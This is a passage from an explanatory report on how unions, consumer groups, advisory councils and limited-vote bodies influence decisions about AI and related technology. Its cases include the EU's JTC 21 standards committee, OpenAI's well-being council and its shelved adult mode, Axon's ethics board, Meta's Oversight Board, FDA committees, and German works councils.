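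The Commission refused to extend its expert-group rules to standard-setting. Those rules bar people with conflicts of interest, and a similar bar in JTC 21 would exclude the companies that build AI systems and understand them best. This is a good reason not to copy all the rules, but it does not explain why the experts' employers should be kept secret. A 2024 court ruling gives the public access to finished standards because they form part of EU law, but the Commission also argued that drafts and minutes do not yet have that status and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

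The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not fully satisfied. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest might also justify releasing agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness.

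On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She accepted that the Commission keeps the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of their work, and she suggested ways to encourage them to be more open. Her finding concerns the Commission's conduct and does not settle whether consumers or workers have enough influence in JTC 21.

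### The acceleration of October 2025

By autumn 2025 the AI standards were badly late. At their meeting of 14–16 October, the Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to have them ready by the last quarter of 2026. JTC 21 was to set up a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, which the working groups would then receive for information and final comments. If a draft passed its Enquiry, JTC 21 could skip the Formal Vote. Comments made during the Enquiry could then be addressed only in the next version of the standard.

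Without a Formal Vote, ETUC can give an Opinion only once. In the ordinary procedure, it could object to the bias standard at the Enquiry, see how the committee responded, and object again before the Formal Vote. On the fast route, a positive Enquiry ends the process, so ETUC's clause on age discrimination has to wait for the next version even if most of the committee likes it. Meanwhile, the software company can rely on the first version once the Commission has cited it.

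However, the fast route may make the remaining Opinion more valuable. A national body that broadly liked a draft could once vote yes with comments and expect the committee to address them before the Formal Vote. Now a yes vote helps send the text to publication with those comments unanswered. A body that thinks the clause on age is essential therefore has a reason to vote no, and if enough others do the same, the committee cannot use the fast route. ETUC's best chance is to persuade several national bodies before the Enquiry closes, which is difficult with 3.6 staff.

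The drafting group may reduce the four organisations' influence more than the loss of the ballot does. They have equal rights with company experts only in working groups, and for six standards the package moved much of the writing to a smaller drafting group. An organisation with a single expert in a working group could easily have nobody in the drafting group, in which case others would have settled the structure of the text before that expert saw it.

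#### The defence and the objections

CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary and that they had consulted the four organisations. They said the working groups would still see each draft and the Enquiry would remain open to all national members and stakeholders. They also said that JTC 21 has drawn wider participation than any earlier European work on AI standards.

Delays in setting standards can also harm affected groups. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to link the start of the rules for high-risk AI to the availability of standards and other support. If lawmakers accept such a link, any extra time JTC 21 spends refining its text will delay the law's protection for job applicants. Long projects also strain small organisations. ECOS said that delays force it to find more money to keep its experts in the discussions.

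ETUC reported in the November edition of the newsletter that some experts in JTC 21's working groups had raised concerns about the decisions, but it did not describe those concerns. The committee's chair responded with an implementation plan meant to take them into account. ECOS and ANEC raised more general objections in their published comments on EU standards law. ECOS warned that a focus on time can damage consensus and quality, and ANEC said that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency.

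Two other decisions narrowed what JTC 21 would discuss. On 30 September 2025 the Technical Board postponed new proposals not directly linked to the Commission's request for AI standards. The working group on risk management had also set aside contributions towards a catalogue of risks so it could finish its main standard sooner, and planned to return to them in 2026. Workers and consumers might have used such a catalogue to list the harms they worry about.

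#### How far the standards had got

In December 2025 the main standards were at very different stages:

| Subject | Position in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Quality management | Enquiry open until 22 January 2026 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | Enquiry expected on 23 January 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | Enquiry expected on 11 February 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | Draft due that month, with an Enquiry planned by February 2026 |
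| Risk management | Working group reviewing more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the text |
| Cybersecurity | Drafters rewriting the text after a review by the Commission |
| Datasets, and bias | Working drafts expected in late 2025 or early 2026 |

The committee's new calendar also set strict time limits for dealing with comments. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had not yet cited any of the standards it had requested for the AI Act.

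### Whether the non-voters changed anything

On 13 June 2025, ETUC's AI task force met to review the drafts on risk management and quality management, and it sent joint comments to the working group. CEN and CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* describes this work and mentions a substantial number of comments on both drafts, but does not identify any that the group accepted. On 14 October, the group agreed unanimously on the quality management text. This could mean that it had met ETUC's main concerns, or that ETUC had stopped pressing them. At the US central bank, as described earlier, non-voters' districts lost out in unanimous meetings too.

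No public record seems to trace a clause in these standards to any of the four organisations. This is weak evidence that they have no influence, because confidentiality rules would keep evidence of it from the public. CEN and CENELEC keep working documents internal, and under their code of conduct participants should not reveal who contributed information that is missing from the official minutes. The four organisations may have won many small changes without being able to prove it.

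They have visibly gained some control over how the committee works. SBS runs the group that writes three of the most important standards, so it can influence the order of business and the time each comment gets. In January 2023, SBS and ETUC also started the task group on inclusiveness, which has surveyed participants and proposed ways to make the committee more inclusive.

Of the non-voters, the Commission has the clearest influence on the text. Seven of its officials are registered in JTC 21 as observers and counsellors, with no vote and no part in the drafting. In February 2025 the Commission reviewed all the drafts and listed problems. It also decided that an existing international standard on AI management did not meet the Act's quality management requirements, and JTC 21 has been writing a European standard intended to meet them. When the Commission found fault with the cybersecurity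 draft later that year, the drafters started a comprehensive rewrite.

The drafters listen to the Commission because it can decline to cite a standard, which would remove most of the standard's value to companies. ETUC has no such power, but it could ask the Commission not to cite a bias standard that ignores age, or ask a national government or the European Parliament to lodge a formal objection after the citation. It could also raise the issue before drafting begins, since the Commission must consult the Advisory Forum on requests for standards. None of these routes depends on the right of Opinion, although an unfavourable Opinion would help show that the committee knew about the problem.

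### The proposed new regulation

On 6 October 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the regulation that governs European standards (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*), mainly to speed up standard-setting. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, the Commission expects the average time to develop a standard to fall from six years to four. The proposal would set clearer deadlines, let companies use interim documents to show that they comply, and create an Expert Centre on European Standardisation to provide strategic direction.

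EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the proposal would also strengthen the obligations on European and national standards bodies to ensure "effective participation" by small firms, civil society, academia and public authorities, and would introduce new transparency and accountability requirements. Its summary mentions neither a vote for the four organisations nor a duty to answer their Opinions with reasons. Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026) reports that national bodies would have to lower the cost of taking part for small firms, and that the existing structure would otherwise stay much the same. It mentions no similar discount for unions or consumer groups.

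SBS and two other business organisations read the proposal similarly. In a statement carried by EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), they welcomed that it broadly keeps the current framework for including stakeholders, but worried that it seems to confine the recognised organisations' role to standards the EU has requested. In SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), they called in December for stronger representation of small firms.

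Such a limit would not affect the standards for high-risk AI, all of which the Commission requested. It could affect voluntary standards, such as JTC 21's planned guidelines on the environmental impact of AI, the subject on which ECOS has the most to offer.

The proposal could also affect the right of Opinion more directly, by letting the Commission send some requests to standards organisations other than the three it now recognises when a need is urgent or highly specialised. AI standards could easily qualify on both grounds. The right of Opinion comes from a decision by CEN and CENELEC and from their agreements with the four organisations, so it would not automatically apply elsewhere. Unless the final regulation requires an equivalent, ETUC could have no right to attach an Opinion if a new body writes the next standard on hiring software. The European Parliament and the Council, which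 represents national governments, can still amend the text before they adopt it.

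## What happens when decision-makers reject the advice

ETUC can at least present its objection to the national bodies before they vote. Advisers to a private company have only the rights the company gives them, and these seldom include a right to an answer. If the company rejects their advice, they can accept the decision, keep arguing in private, tell the public or leave. OpenAI and the police supplier Axon each went ahead with a product that its advisers opposed, then later put that product on hold.

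### OpenAI's council on well-being

OpenAI announced its council on 14 October 2025. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), members use regular check-ins and recurring meetings to advise the company, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. OpenAI says "we remain responsible for the decisions we make". The terms neither require OpenAI to reply to the council nor give members the right to publish their advice.

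OpenAI's expert council on well-being had eight members, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI*. By June 2026, OpenAI's page listed only six. The page gave no reason for the absence of Sara Johansen and Andrew Przybylski, so the change doesn't show that they left in protest.

OpenAI says that some members influenced its parental controls before the council formally existed, by helping it decide which controls to build first and by commenting on the messages it sends to parents when a teenager seems to be in distress, which led it to change their tone. Advice works best in cases like this, where the company already wanted to build the controls and needed help doing it well.

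The dispute over erotica began on the day OpenAI announced the council, which had held its first session the week before. Hours after the announcement, chief executive Sam Altman said on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults, without warning his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

In January 2026 OpenAI told the council it was going ahead with this "adult mode" despite members' reservations. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, describes the members as unanimous and furious. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors could find ways to access the mode. One member, citing users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide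 coach". The Decoder calls this a unanimous vote, which would not have bound OpenAI, but the Journal describes only unanimous opposition.

In early March OpenAI postponed the launch of adult mode but said it still planned to release it. The Journal published its report later that month. On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), the company wanted to research the long-term effects of explicit chats and emotional attachments before deciding. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September that the feature still had no launch date.

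#### Why OpenAI shelved the feature

OpenAI heard the council's advice in January and carried on with adult mode, so the advice was not enough to stop it. The Journal's report cannot explain the postponement in early March either, because it came out afterwards, although OpenAI may already have known that reporters were asking questions.

OpenAI's engineers could measure a serious problem with its age checks. The company planned to keep minors out with software that predicts a user's age, but at one point this software classified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that would have let as many as 12 million past the check. The Next Web gives an error rate of about 10%. The engineers also found that models trained on sexual material produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which they struggled to filter out.

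Some investors also asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", The Next Web reported, citing the Financial Times. The company was already facing at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.

OpenAI was also cutting back on other consumer products, and in the same few days it closed its video app, Sora, and scaled back shopping inside ChatGPT. In Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026), Gus Hurwitz of the University of Pennsylvania called the shelving of erotica first of all "a pure business decision" and said that companies avoid alarming potential investors with legal uncertainty. Jessica Ji of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology pointed instead to growing public pressure over child safety and mental health. The cuts to Sora and shopping suggest that OpenAI would drop a consumer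 feature for business reasons, whatever its well-being advisers thought.

Staff raised some of the same concerns as the council. OpenAI's internal documents listed emotional overreliance among the risks of adult mode, so either group could have prompted the company's later promise to research emotional attachments. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) attributes the decision to staff and investors and does not mention the council. Objecting may have been riskier for staff than for council members. Thubron reports in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* that OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who had opposed the feature. OpenAI attributes the dismissal to a sex discrimination allegation against her, which she denies, and says her opposition had nothing to do with it.

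The advisers probably contributed by making an already troubled product harder to defend. If OpenAI had released it and a teenager had come to harm, the family's lawyers could have cited a unanimous warning from experts the company had picked. But the age checks, the investors and the change of business focus could plausibly have stopped adult mode without the council, and public evidence doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

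The council's members were experts, so this episode tests advice without power, not representation by affected groups. No teenager, parent, or adult who wanted the feature sat on the council as a representative, although the decision affected all three groups. Some staff worried that banning erotica relied on the same logic once used to ban LGBT topics. A council elected by adult users might have advised OpenAI to release adult mode.

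At least one adviser remained on working terms with the company. Mathilde Cerioli, a council member who works for a non-profit concerned with children and AI, spoke on a panel about teenagers and AI that OpenAI held in October 2026 (Langreo, 2026, *At OpenAI Forum, Discussion Focuses on Stronger Teen Safety Measures*).

### Axon's ethics board

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and body cameras, had an AI Ethics Board of a dozen or so academics, lawyers, activists and former police officers. For about four years the company often took the board's advice, including a ban on facial recognition in its body cameras, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) adds that Axon withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media. The company also set up a separate coalition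 of community leaders because the board insisted that communities, not the police, were Axon's ultimate customers.

The board spent more than a year considering drones armed with Tasers. In spring 2022 it voted 8–4 against even a narrow pilot, in which police would use a drone only when it might spare an officer from having to fire a gun. Members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they specified the controls a responsible pilot would need, and they began writing a public report.

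Then gunmen killed people at a supermarket in Buffalo and a school in Uvalde. On 2 June Axon announced that it had formally begun developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings, including in schools. The board had never considered this use. Members had pleaded with the company to hold back. They objected to the weapon and to the live camera surveillance that would direct it, a kind of surveillance they had warned Axon against for years.

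Nine members announced their resignation on 6 June. They accepted that their role was advisory and that Axon had rejected their advice before, but they objected that it had bypassed its commitment to consult them and rushed ahead against their urging.

Axon halted the project within days of announcing it. Press accounts disagree about whether the resignations came first. *Company halts plans for Taser drone* (Balsamo, 2022) reported that the halt followed the resignations, while Al-Sibai reported that Axon pulled the plan and the members resigned anyway. In his statement on the pause, the chief executive, Rick Smith, expressed regret that some members had chosen to withdraw, so he knew by then that they were leaving. He may also have been reacting to wider public criticism. *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (Government Fleet, 2022) quotes him as saying that the announcement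 was meant to start a conversation.

Axon kept pursuing drones. At a conference some months later, Smith announced partnerships with several drone companies, according to The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school*. By September 2023 Axon had bought a maker of military drones. In November 2026 it announced a $1.2 billion investment in the drone company Skydio that makes Axon the only seller of Skydio drones to public safety agencies in the United States and Canada, according to Police1's *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police*. These drones give officers an early view of an incident, a very different use from the one the board opposed.

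Axon also has new advisers. In a November 2026 press release, it credited an "independent Ethics & Equity Advisory Council" with guiding the design of its products.

### Publicity and resignation as sanctions

Publicity should change a decision when the expected damage from exposure exceeds the gain from ignoring the advice. Axon's case shows that disclosure alone may do very little damage. Axon went ahead even though exposure was certain, since its own announcement disclosed, near the end, that most of the board had advised it not to proceed. Police Magazine reproduced the passage. The nine resignations a few days later were much harder to treat as a minor detail, because they showed how seriously the members took the matter.

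At OpenAI, people familiar with the January meeting talked to a newspaper, and the advisers kept their seats. The advisers gave up less than they would have by resigning, but this route depended on someone being willing to leak. The leak cannot explain OpenAI's whole retreat, because the company had already postponed the feature, but it may have helped turn the postponement into an indefinite hold.

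The drawback of resigning is that advisers can do it only once. Axon's advisory board had valued learning the company's plans early, because it let members warn the public and legislators. The nine who resigned gave this up. Axon could then choose their successors, and it had reason to prefer people less likely to resign. If the company brings back the armed drone, the former members who studied it for more than a year will have to object from outside.

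A credible threat to resign would be more useful to advisers than resigning, because they could use it again. The threat is credible only if enough of them would leave. A company can describe one departure as a personal matter, but Axon could hardly say that when nine of its advisers resigned at once. Threats work best for advisers whom the public or the company's customers respect. If the parents' association left the chatbot company's council, few people would notice unless a journalist already knew why it had joined.

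Both companies paused their products without promising to abandon them. A company loses little by pausing a product that is not ready, and it can end the pause once attention has faded. Advisers could ask the company to promise to consult them before work resumes, though Axon had already broken a promise to consult.

The well-known OpenAI and Axon cases also make these sanctions look more effective than they are, because outsiders know about those advisers only because somebody talked or resigned. When advisers quietly accept a refusal, there is usually no public record of their advice, so nobody can calculate how often companies reject it without consequences.

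### Meta's Oversight Board

A duty to reply lets advisers get publicity without leaking or resigning. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, accepted this duty when it set up its Oversight Board. The Board published its first decisions about Meta's content moderation in January 2021. Its members are outside experts in subjects such as law, human rights and journalism. Users do not elect them, so they are proxy representatives.

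Meta's Oversight Board can recommend changes to the company's general policies, which apply to billions of posts. Meta can reject these recommendations, but it must respond to them publicly within 60 days. The Board's rulings on single cases, however, are binding. If it decides that Meta should restore a deleted post, Meta must do so within seven days unless this would break the law.

The Board used both powers together in a case about altered video. In February 2024 it upheld Meta's decision to leave up a clip of President Joe Biden that had been edited to misrepresent what he did. Meta's rule covered only video made with AI that showed people saying things they had not said, and this clip had been edited without AI. The Board called the rule incoherent and recommended extending it to audio and to content showing people doing things they had not done. It also recommended that Meta label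 altered material that broke no other rule instead of removing it.

Meta replied on 5 April, the sixtieth day. It agreed to label a wider range of AI-generated video, audio and images from May, and to stop removing material solely under the old rule from July. Meta had already announced a plan to label AI-generated images the day after the Board's decision, and had almost certainly developed that plan before the decision. The Board is therefore more likely to have influenced the wider scope of the labels and the end of those removals than the idea of labelling.

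Meta's duty to reply applies only after the Oversight Board has given advice, so Meta can make a large change first. In January 2025 it ended third-party fact-checking in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. That April the Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure, and made recommendations about them. Meta had to answer these, but the new rules were already in force.

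In December 2025 the Board reported that Meta had implemented 75% of its more than 300 recommendations. The Board made this count itself, relying on Meta for much of the evidence, and it has an interest in a high figure because it would struggle to justify its existence if Meta ignored it. The categories in the Board's earlier reports are more useful than the total. They separated recommendations that Meta had demonstrably carried out from those on which it merely reported progress and those covering work it said it was already doing.

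Even a reluctant reply can help advisers. When Meta's Oversight Board reviewed cross-check, a system that gave politicians, celebrities and other prominent users extra protection from content removal, it made 32 recommendations. Meta agreed to adopt 26 of them in full or in part. It refused to label the protected accounts publicly, but it had to give reasons, which critics could then dispute. A duty to reply is much weaker if "we have considered this carefully" counts as an answer. The duty should require the decision-maker to state what it will do, why, and by when.

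### The Food and Drug Administration's committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has consulted outside committees on medicines and devices for decades. The committees only advise, but many vote in public, so researchers can compare their votes with the agency's decisions.

Most voting members are scientists and doctors. Consumer representatives normally vote on drug committees but not on medical device panels, and the same is usually true of patient representatives. Industry representatives vote on neither. Companies can manage without a vote because the applicant presents its own case at the meeting and negotiates with FDA staff for months beforehand.

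Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs*, examined drug committees from 2010 to 2021. The agency's action matched the vote in 262 of 298 cases, or 88%. The rate varied with what the committee had recommended:

| Committee's vote | Number of votes | FDA acted accordingly |
|---|---|---|
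| For approving a new drug | 147 | 142 (97%) |
| Against approving a new drug | 60 | 40 (67%) |
| For approving a new use of an existing drug | 36 | 33 (92%) |
| Against approving a new use | 21 | 18 (86%) |

The FDA approved a third of the new drugs that its advisory committees had voted against. The figures depend on how researchers classify decisions, because a drug that the agency first refuses and later approves can count as either agreement or disagreement. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross reported in 2019 that the FDA had disagreed with 22% of its committees' recommendations between 2008 and 2015, and that it was usually stricter than the committees when they disagreed.

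Aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, shows that a negative vote can have little effect. In November 2020, ten members of the FDA's advisory committee voted that the main favourable trial was not sufficient evidence that the drug worked, one was uncertain, and none voted in favour. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 based on its ability to clear a protein from the brain, which the agency had not asked the committee to assess as a basis for approval. Three members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues. Unlike those at Axon, these resignations did not reverse the decision. They added to the controversy, and in 2022 the public insurer Medicare largely limited coverage to patients in clinical trials. The advisers' arguments may therefore have influenced Medicare more than the FDA.

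The FDA also decides when to consult its advisory committees. Daval and colleagues found that drug committees met 50 times in 2012 but only 18 times in 2021. By law, if the agency approves a drug with a new active ingredient without consulting a committee, it must explain why. This extends the duty to reply to cases where the agency never asked for advice, and a similar rule would have been useful to Axon's board.

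#### Generative AI for mental health

On 6 November 2025 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed mental-health devices that use generative AI. The agency had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, but none that used generative AI to treat a mental health condition. It asked members to consider a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor would prescribe to adults with depression, and then variations such as making it available without a prescription or offering it to younger patients.

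Members thought such devices could help people who have no access to a therapist, but worried that a chatbot might give false information or miss signs that a patient was suicidal. They discussed the need for good clinical evidence, human involvement and monitoring after release. Children raised further concerns.

The committee did not vote, which was reasonable because there was no product to approve and a discussion can convey doubts that a yes or no would hide. But without a vote, outsiders have no clear recommendation to compare with what the FDA does later. If the agency requires human supervision for one device and not for another, it could cite members' remarks in support of both decisions.

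The chatbot company in the running example might avoid this process. The FDA regulates products intended to diagnose or treat a condition, and the company sells its chatbot as a companion. Teenagers may use it as a therapist, but the company could argue that it did not intend that use.

### Why adoption rates overstate influence

Researchers and advisory bodies often measure success by the share of recommendations that decision-makers adopt. Although this rate is easy to calculate, it is hard to interpret because it includes advice that matched what decision-makers already planned to do.

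Suppose a council gives the chatbot company 100 recommendations. The company had already planned to do 60 of these things, and does them. Of the other 40, it adopts 15. The adoption rate is 75%, but the council changed only 15 decisions. In general, if *q* is the share of advice that matches existing plans, and the company follows a share *r* of the rest, then

adoption rate = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *r*.

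Only the second part is influence. If the company carries out everything it had already planned, as the formula assumes, an adoption rate of 75% is compatible with any influence from zero (if *q* is 75%) to 75% (if *q* is zero). The Oversight Board's figure and the FDA's 88% both have this problem, although the FDA approved 20 drugs against its committees' votes, so advice and decision clearly differed in at least those cases.

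If a second council made only the 40 recommendations that the company had not planned, and the company adopted the same 15, the council's adoption rate would be 37.5%. That is half the first council's rate, though both had the same influence. So councils that want to look successful have a reason to recommend what the company is about to do anyway. They can also split one easy request into five, because the rate counts every recommendation equally, whether it is to reword a help page or cancel a drone.

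Adoption rates can also fail to capture an advisory council's influence. A product manager who expects the council to object may drop a feature before anyone proposes it, so the council never makes a recommendation to count. Partly adopting one major demand may also matter more than fully adopting ten minor ones.

The chatbot company could make its council's influence easier to measure by giving an auditor its provisional decision in writing before the council meets. Anyone with access could later compare the provisional decision, the advice and the final decision. The FDA does something similar when it publishes briefing documents before its committees meet, since these often indicate which decision its staff favour. The document for aducanumab was largely favourable, although an agency statistician dissented. The committee disagreed with the document, and the agency approved the drug anyway.

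This method can fail if managers write an extreme plan so they can appear to compromise, or if they avoid recording a firm plan. Some decisions also change for several reasons at once, as OpenAI's did. Still, a dated plan would be much better evidence than a company's recollection of what it intended.

### A ledger of participation

*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes tracking what happens to advice in a "participation ledger", a database that links each public contribution to the changes made in response. Each change would be paired with at least one test that people can rerun on later versions.

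The parents' association pointed out earlier that the chatbot's one-hour limit resets at midnight. The ledger would store this comment as a *contribution* and record who made it, their role, what they consented to and whether anyone paid them. When engineers fixed the counter, they would record a *change*, link it to the comment and add a *test* in which a simulated teenager starts chatting at 11 p.m. and the system must stop the conversation at midnight. If an update six months later brought the fault back, the test would fail and everyone with access could see the failure.

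Repeatable tests are the proposal's most useful feature. Companies can quietly undo a concession after the consultation ends, and a short test would catch this for well-defined behaviour such as a time limit. Tests would be less useful in the disputes at OpenAI and Axon, where advisers objected to the whole product, because testing how a Taser drone behaves can't settle whether a school should have one.

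Mushkani examined the public documents of four urban planning projects that used AI and involved residents. Three described how they recruited participants, but only one specified the terms of payment. Three partly documented the links between what residents contributed and what changed, and one did not document them at all. The projects may have kept better records in private, but an outsider trying to check the residents' influence could have learned little more than with the European AI standards.

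The ledger would record what a system's maintainers claim to have changed in response to a contribution, but Mushkani acknowledges that it would not establish that the contribution caused the change. It therefore would not measure influence in the sense used here. A company could link a parent's comment to a fix it had already scheduled. The proposed log would make later tampering detectable, but not a false entry made at the start. If the company also logged its dated plan before asking for advice, such false entries would be easier to detect.

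The basic ledger design links contributions to the changes they led to. If a contribution led to no change, a reader could not tell whether the company had refused it, forgotten it or not yet dealt with it. A duty to reply would require the company to record a decision, a reason and a date. The ledger would then show whether the company later did what it had promised.

Mushkani also proposes "capability vouchers", which would let an authorised community steward request conditions on a function or a pause in its use. If the midnight test failed, for instance, the association could have the feature switched off until engineers repaired it. The vouchers would give the steward real power only if the organisation running the system had agreed to obey them or was bound by contract to do so. A city buying software could include this obligation in the purchase contract. A company that issues vouchers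 voluntarily could presumably withdraw them.

Nobody has yet reported how the ledger works in a live public service. Mushkani checked that sample entries fitted the data format, which shows that the records can be made but not that they change anyone's behaviour. Organisations might concentrate on filling in the fields. Detailed records could also expose critics to retaliation, which is serious for a welfare claimant who reports a fault in the agency's software. Mushkani suggests pseudonyms and restricted access, which would protect the claimant but make it harder for outsiders to verify that the agency had listened.

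## Votes limited to certain matters

A limited vote counts only on listed matters, so it gives a member power over some decisions and none over others. Similarly, a parents' association that could switch off a product's chatbot whenever a specified test failed would have power over that feature but not over the rest of the product. A limited vote may not change a decision if the other members agree with each other, even though it seems a clear improvement on advice.

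### How often a vote decides the outcome

In 1965 the American lawyer John Banzhaf published what became the best-known measure of voting power. It defines a member's power as the probability that a motion would pass with that member's support and fail without it, assuming each other member independently votes yes or no with equal probability.

Banzhaf showed that a member can have many votes and no power. In 1964 the six seats on the governing board of Nassau County, New York, carried 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a motion needed 58 to pass. Any two of the three largest seats could pass a motion. The three smaller seats and one of the largest had at most 56 votes together, so the seat with 21 votes was never decisive.

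Suppose the chatbot company's safety committee has seven ordinary members, and the parents' association gets two representatives who vote only on matters affecting minors. When all nine vote, a motion needs five votes to pass. One representative's vote decides the outcome if exactly four of the other eight vote yes. That happens in 70 of the 256 ways they can vote, a probability of 0.27. If the two representatives always vote together, they decide the outcome when three or four of the seven ordinary members vote yes, which happens in 70 of 128 ways, a probability of 0.55. If a fifth of the committee's motions concern minors, the pair will decide about 11% of all motions, because they can't vote on the rest.

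The seven ordinary members lose some power. When only they vote, each is decisive with probability 20/64, or 0.31. When the two representatives also vote, as a bloc, that probability falls to 15/64, or 0.23.

Real committee members do not vote at random. If four of the seven are managers who always vote together, and the other three vote independently, the two representatives are decisive only one time in eight. If all seven vote together, they always have the five votes needed to decide the matter, and the representatives' power is zero. The representatives' power can therefore be 0.55 or zero depending on how the other members vote, which an outsider cannot learn from the committee's rules.

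A vote that is never decisive may still be useful. The research on the US central bank suggests that a chair who wants a consensus has to consult everyone who votes. But an affected group should ask how the ordinary members usually vote before it gives up much for two seats.

### German works councils and monitoring technology

Under Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, which employees elect, before introducing technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The council can withhold its agreement without having to outvote anyone. Since the 1970s the Federal Labour Court has applied the rule to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer's purpose. In 2018 it applied the rule even to attendance records in an ordinary spreadsheet, so much workplace AI is likely to be covered.

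Suppose a German company wants software that scores the people who review reported chats, and its works council refuses to agree to it. Either side can take the dispute to a conciliation committee, which has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. If the two sides cannot agree on a chair, the labour court appoints one. The chair abstains from the first vote and joins a second only if the first produces no majority. The committee's decision replaces the missing agreement. Until there is an agreement or a decision, the council can ask the court to stop the company from using the software.

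Neither side can impose its view, and each has to consider what the chair would accept. The employer might want individual scores for every reviewer and the council might want none, while the chair might allow them only for the first three months of training. The council probably won't get everything it wants, but it can get something without being believed or liked.

Since 2021 the Act has also treated an outside expert as necessary whenever a works council has to assess AI, so the employer pays for one. This partly addresses the complaint that employees' representatives do not understand the technology.

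An employer can reduce its works council's rights over an AI tool through technical choices, such as which kind of account staff use. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court rejected a works council's request for an emergency order about ChatGPT. The employer had allowed staff to use it in a web browser, through accounts they opened themselves. OpenAI might record what they typed, but the employer could not see those records, so the court found that the employer was not monitoring staff. The court also treated the company's guidelines on using ChatGPT as rules about how to do the work, over which the council has no right of co-determination. The case would probably have been different if staff had used a company account with logs open to managers.

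In July 2024 the Federal Labour Court considered headsets that a clothing chain gave its shop staff. The headsets counted as monitoring technology because supervisors could listen in, even though the system did not record conversations. That made them subject to co-determination, but the local works council lost because the company ran the system centrally, so the right belonged to the company-wide council. The headsets were not AI, but the same reasoning would apply to voice software.

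### The Māori board on Auckland's committees

Auckland's Independent Māori Statutory Board received votes on certain matters rather than full voting rights. A royal commission had recommended three Māori seats on the city's new council, but according to the NZ Herald, the government rejected the idea and created the board instead.

Under the *Local Government (Auckland Council) Act 2009*, the Independent Māori Statutory Board, which adopted the name Houkura in 2024, appoints up to two people to each council committee that deals with "the management and stewardship of natural and physical resources". The council may also invite the board onto other committees. These appointees vote, according to Auckland Council's *Houkura (Independent Māori Statutory Board)*. They have no vote on the governing body, which consists of the mayor and councillors.

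Seven of Houkura's nine members represent mana whenua, Māori groups with ancestral authority in the area. The other two represent Māori in Auckland whose ancestral ties lie elsewhere. Mana whenua groups nominate a selection body, which chooses the members for three-year terms. The members have a partial mandate, since these groups can influence who gets the next term. But the Act makes the board independent of them, and nobody can instruct its members how to vote.

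In a statement published by Scoop as *Board members set to hold balance of power in Auckland*, councillor Cameron Brewer predicted that the two appointees would sometimes decide the vote, because councillors often split evenly. The Banzhaf measure supports this in principle. On a committee of all 21 elected members and two from the board, the two board members voting together would decide the outcome about 34% of the time if everyone else voted at random.

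A meeting in late 2024 came very close to Brewer's prediction. The council's policy and planning committee was deciding whether to oppose the Treaty Principles Bill, which would have defined the principles of New Zealand's founding treaty with Māori. A councillor proposed an amendment to remove the words that expressed opposition. The reporter Kvigstad describes two Houkura members speaking for outright opposition and one of them urging the committee to reject the amendment. The committee tied 10–10, and the chair's casting vote defeated the amendment. If both Houkura members voted as they spoke, it would have passed 10–8 without them. The motion to oppose the bill then passed 11–8 with one abstention, and would have passed even without the two members' votes.

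Limited votes can also give representatives leverage over matters they cannot vote on. After 11 councillors voted against Māori seats for the 2025 elections, Tau Henare, the board's deputy chair, vowed to oppose everything they put forward, the NZ Herald reported. He had no vote on the seats, but he could make the councillors' other business harder. Such a threat may be effective, but critics can fairly object that a representative with a vote on water policy ought to judge a water proposal on its merits.

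#### The ban of 2026

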